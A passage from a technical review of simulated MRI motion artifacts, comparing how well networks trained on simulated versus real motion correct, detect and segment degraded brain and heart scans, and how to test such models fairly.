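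The results are clearer with LPIPS, which compares a pretrained network's responses to two images (lower is better). Training on simulated motion made LPIPS worse than leaving the scans uncorrected, by 0.009 at Changhai and 0.012 at 411 Hospital. Training on real motion improved it by 0.049 and 0.038.

Guo and colleagues used a crude simulator, which limits what the comparison shows. It removed some k-space lines and did not rotate the head. It also added random phase errors, whereas a real shift adds a linear phase ramp, by the shift theorem. Real data beat this simulator, but the margin might be smaller against one that modeled coils, rotations and realistic timing.

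Simulated data was still useful as a supplement. When trained on both simulated and real pairs, the same network reached an SSIM of 0.613 at Changhai and 0.663 at 411 Hospital, higher than the copies trained on only one kind. But its PSNR was lower at both sites than that of the copy trained on real motion, and it had more training pairs in total. With further components added, the network reduced the share of volumes that radiologists considered below diagnostic quality from 51% to 28%.

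### Detecting bad scans

With a program that flags bad scans, a technologist could repeat a sequence while the patient is still in the scanner. Training such a program requires many scans with known faults, which simulators can supply in any number. In *Automatic detection of simulated artifacts on T1w magnetic resonance images* (October 2026), Hendriks, Mutsaerts and colleagues used TorchIO to add blurring, ghosting, motion or noise, each at ten severities, to 1,000 good T1-weighted head scans, which gave 40,000 degraded images.

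They compared fixed rules, classical machine learning and deep learning. The rules and the classical models worked from 62 image-quality measurements produced by MRIQC, while the deep networks received the images themselves. The score was Youden's index:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of bad scans that the program flags, and specificity is the share of good scans that it passes. The score is their sum minus 1, so guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. A program that flags 90% of bad scans and passes 95% of good ones scores 0.85.

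The deep networks scored between 0.83 and 0.97 across the four artifact types. The other two approaches reached at least 0.75 at high severities, but no more than 0.15 on subtle ghosting and noise. Human raters checked some of the images and agreed well with one another, which suggests that the severity steps were visible.

All these results are for simulated artifacts, and the deep networks' lead may not carry over to real ones. A network that receives the whole image can pick up traces that only the simulator leaves, such as TorchIO's interpolation blur or negative values in the air. The 62 summary measurements are less likely to capture these traces. The deep networks' lead may therefore come from detecting artifacts better, from detecting TorchIO's traces better, or both. Hendriks and colleagues split the data by participant, which keeps a network from relying on features of individual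 people but does not remove the simulator's traces.

Sciarra, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automated SSIM regression for detection and quantification of motion artefacts*, trained networks to predict the SSIM of a brain scan without its clean counterpart. The predicted score indicates how badly a scan is damaged, not just whether it is. Training requires scans with known SSIM, which are easy to simulate because the clean original exists. In their comparison, ResNet-18, a fairly small network, did best when the training images also varied in contrast. This fits the findings of Bricout and colleagues, whose motion estimators also did better on real scans after similar training.

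Guo and colleagues trained a motion detector only on real artifacts, to help train their correction model. They used 428 volumes with real motion and 428 clean ones, all from Changhai Hospital. The detector correctly classified 94.2% of a validation set of 256. On a balanced set, that accuracy corresponds to a Youden's index of about 0.88, which is within the range that Hendriks and colleagues found for simulated artifacts. But the two tests used different scans and a different mix of severities, and Guo and colleagues did not report the detector's accuracy at the other two hospitals.

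Even a good detector produces false alarms when most scans are fine. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks 1,000 sequences, 160 of which have moderate or severe motion, as in Andre's survey. It flags 144 of the bad sequences and 42 of the good ones, so nearly a quarter of its warnings are wrong. Developers will not see this if they measure accuracy on a set where at least half the scans are bad.

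### Training segmentation models on simulated artifacts

Shaw and colleagues designed their motion simulator to train segmentation models on scans degraded by motion, and several experiments suggest that such training helps. Mathai and colleagues recovered most of the Dice lost to simulated motion by training on it, and Boone and colleagues cut their average loss by more than half. The Michigan group that ran the tumour stress test warned that a network trained this way may learn the simulator's own pattern instead of becoming robust to artifacts in general.

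The two sides disagree mainly about what the rise in scores means. In both experiments above, the same simulator produced the artifacts in the training and test data. The scores therefore show that the networks had learned to handle that simulator's artifacts, which is consistent with either view.

For example, Mathai's networks learned to draw oversized outlines. These raise the Dice score on a test set where the simulator has shifted the anatomy in the same way as in training, because they overlap the misplaced reference better. They would lower the score on a real scan with a correctly placed reference.

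By default, TorchIO avoids this mismatch by taking the centre of k-space from the unmoved head. A segmentation network trained on these scans can therefore learn to always rely on the broad shapes in a corrupted scan and discount only the fine detail. This works for every TorchIO scan with two movements, but not when a patient moves while the scanner records the centre of k-space.

Testing on held-out patients does not solve the problem if their scans come from the same simulator, because the anatomy is new but the artifact pattern is not. Suppose a model has a Dice score of 0.90 on clean scans, 0.70 on simulated motion and 0.80 on real motion. After training on the simulator, it might score 0.88 on simulated motion and 0.81 on real motion. The drop in Dice caused by motion would then shrink from 0.20 to 0.02 on simulated scans, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 on real ones. These numbers are invented,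 but the correction network trained on TorchIO pairs did worse than this, improving simulated scans and damaging real ones.

Shaw, Sudre and colleagues (2020), in *A Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Model for Decoupling Sources of MRI Image Quality*, went a step further and applied a segmentation model trained on simulated artifacts to real bad scans. Like their 2021 model, this network outlines grey matter and estimates its own uncertainty, σ², at each voxel. It learns both by minimising

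loss = CE / σ² + ½ · log σ²

where CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of how wrong the predicted tissue class is. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ² = 2 · CE, so the network gains by reporting high uncertainty where it expects to be wrong. It loses by doing so everywhere, because the second term grows.

To separate the causes of uncertainty, they first trained a network on clean scans, then another for each kind of artifact (spikes, noise, missing outer lines and folded copies). Finally, they trained one network to reproduce all the separate estimates, assuming that these sum to the total uncertainty. The training images came from 272 scans without visible artifacts. About half had a simulated artifact added, but none had simulated motion.

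Shaw and colleagues then ran the final network on real scans that expert raters had marked as low quality. The estimated uncertainty was generally higher in the damaged regions, which suggests that some of what the network learned from simulated artifacts carried over to real ones. But they show this in selected examples and give no Dice scores for these scans, and a network can locate an artifact correctly and still outline the tissue beneath it wrongly. Under heavy simulated noise, one part of the uncertainty estimate even fell, because the network stopped relying on the image and defaulted to where grey matter usually lies.

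### Fairer tests for a model trained on artifacts

A second simulator makes a fairer test than the one used in training, especially if it works differently. A developer who trained with TorchIO could test with a program that starts from raw coil data and follows the scanner's recording order, like the one by Dabrowski and colleagues. Two programs that both start from magnitude images would share many omissions, so success on both would mean less. Changing only one simulator's settings is a weaker test still, but a useful first check. If performance drops sharply when the rotation limit goes from 2° to 3°, the model has probably learned the settings.

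Training can also use alterations unlike those in the test. Vaish and colleagues trained this way, but their gains were still larger on simulated corruptions than on scans from other hospitals.

Real scans with motion are the best test, and a developer can use them without matching every simulated setting to a real one. The developer can train two copies of the segmentation model, one with simulated artifacts and one without, and run both on the same still and motion-affected scans. The CMRxMotion heart scans are suited to testing accuracy, and MR-ART to testing consistency. If simulated training helps, the copy trained with artifacts should lose less accuracy on the motion-affected scans and do no worse on the still ones. The developer should keep all the real test scans out of training, or the test will be unfair for the same reason as the simulated one.
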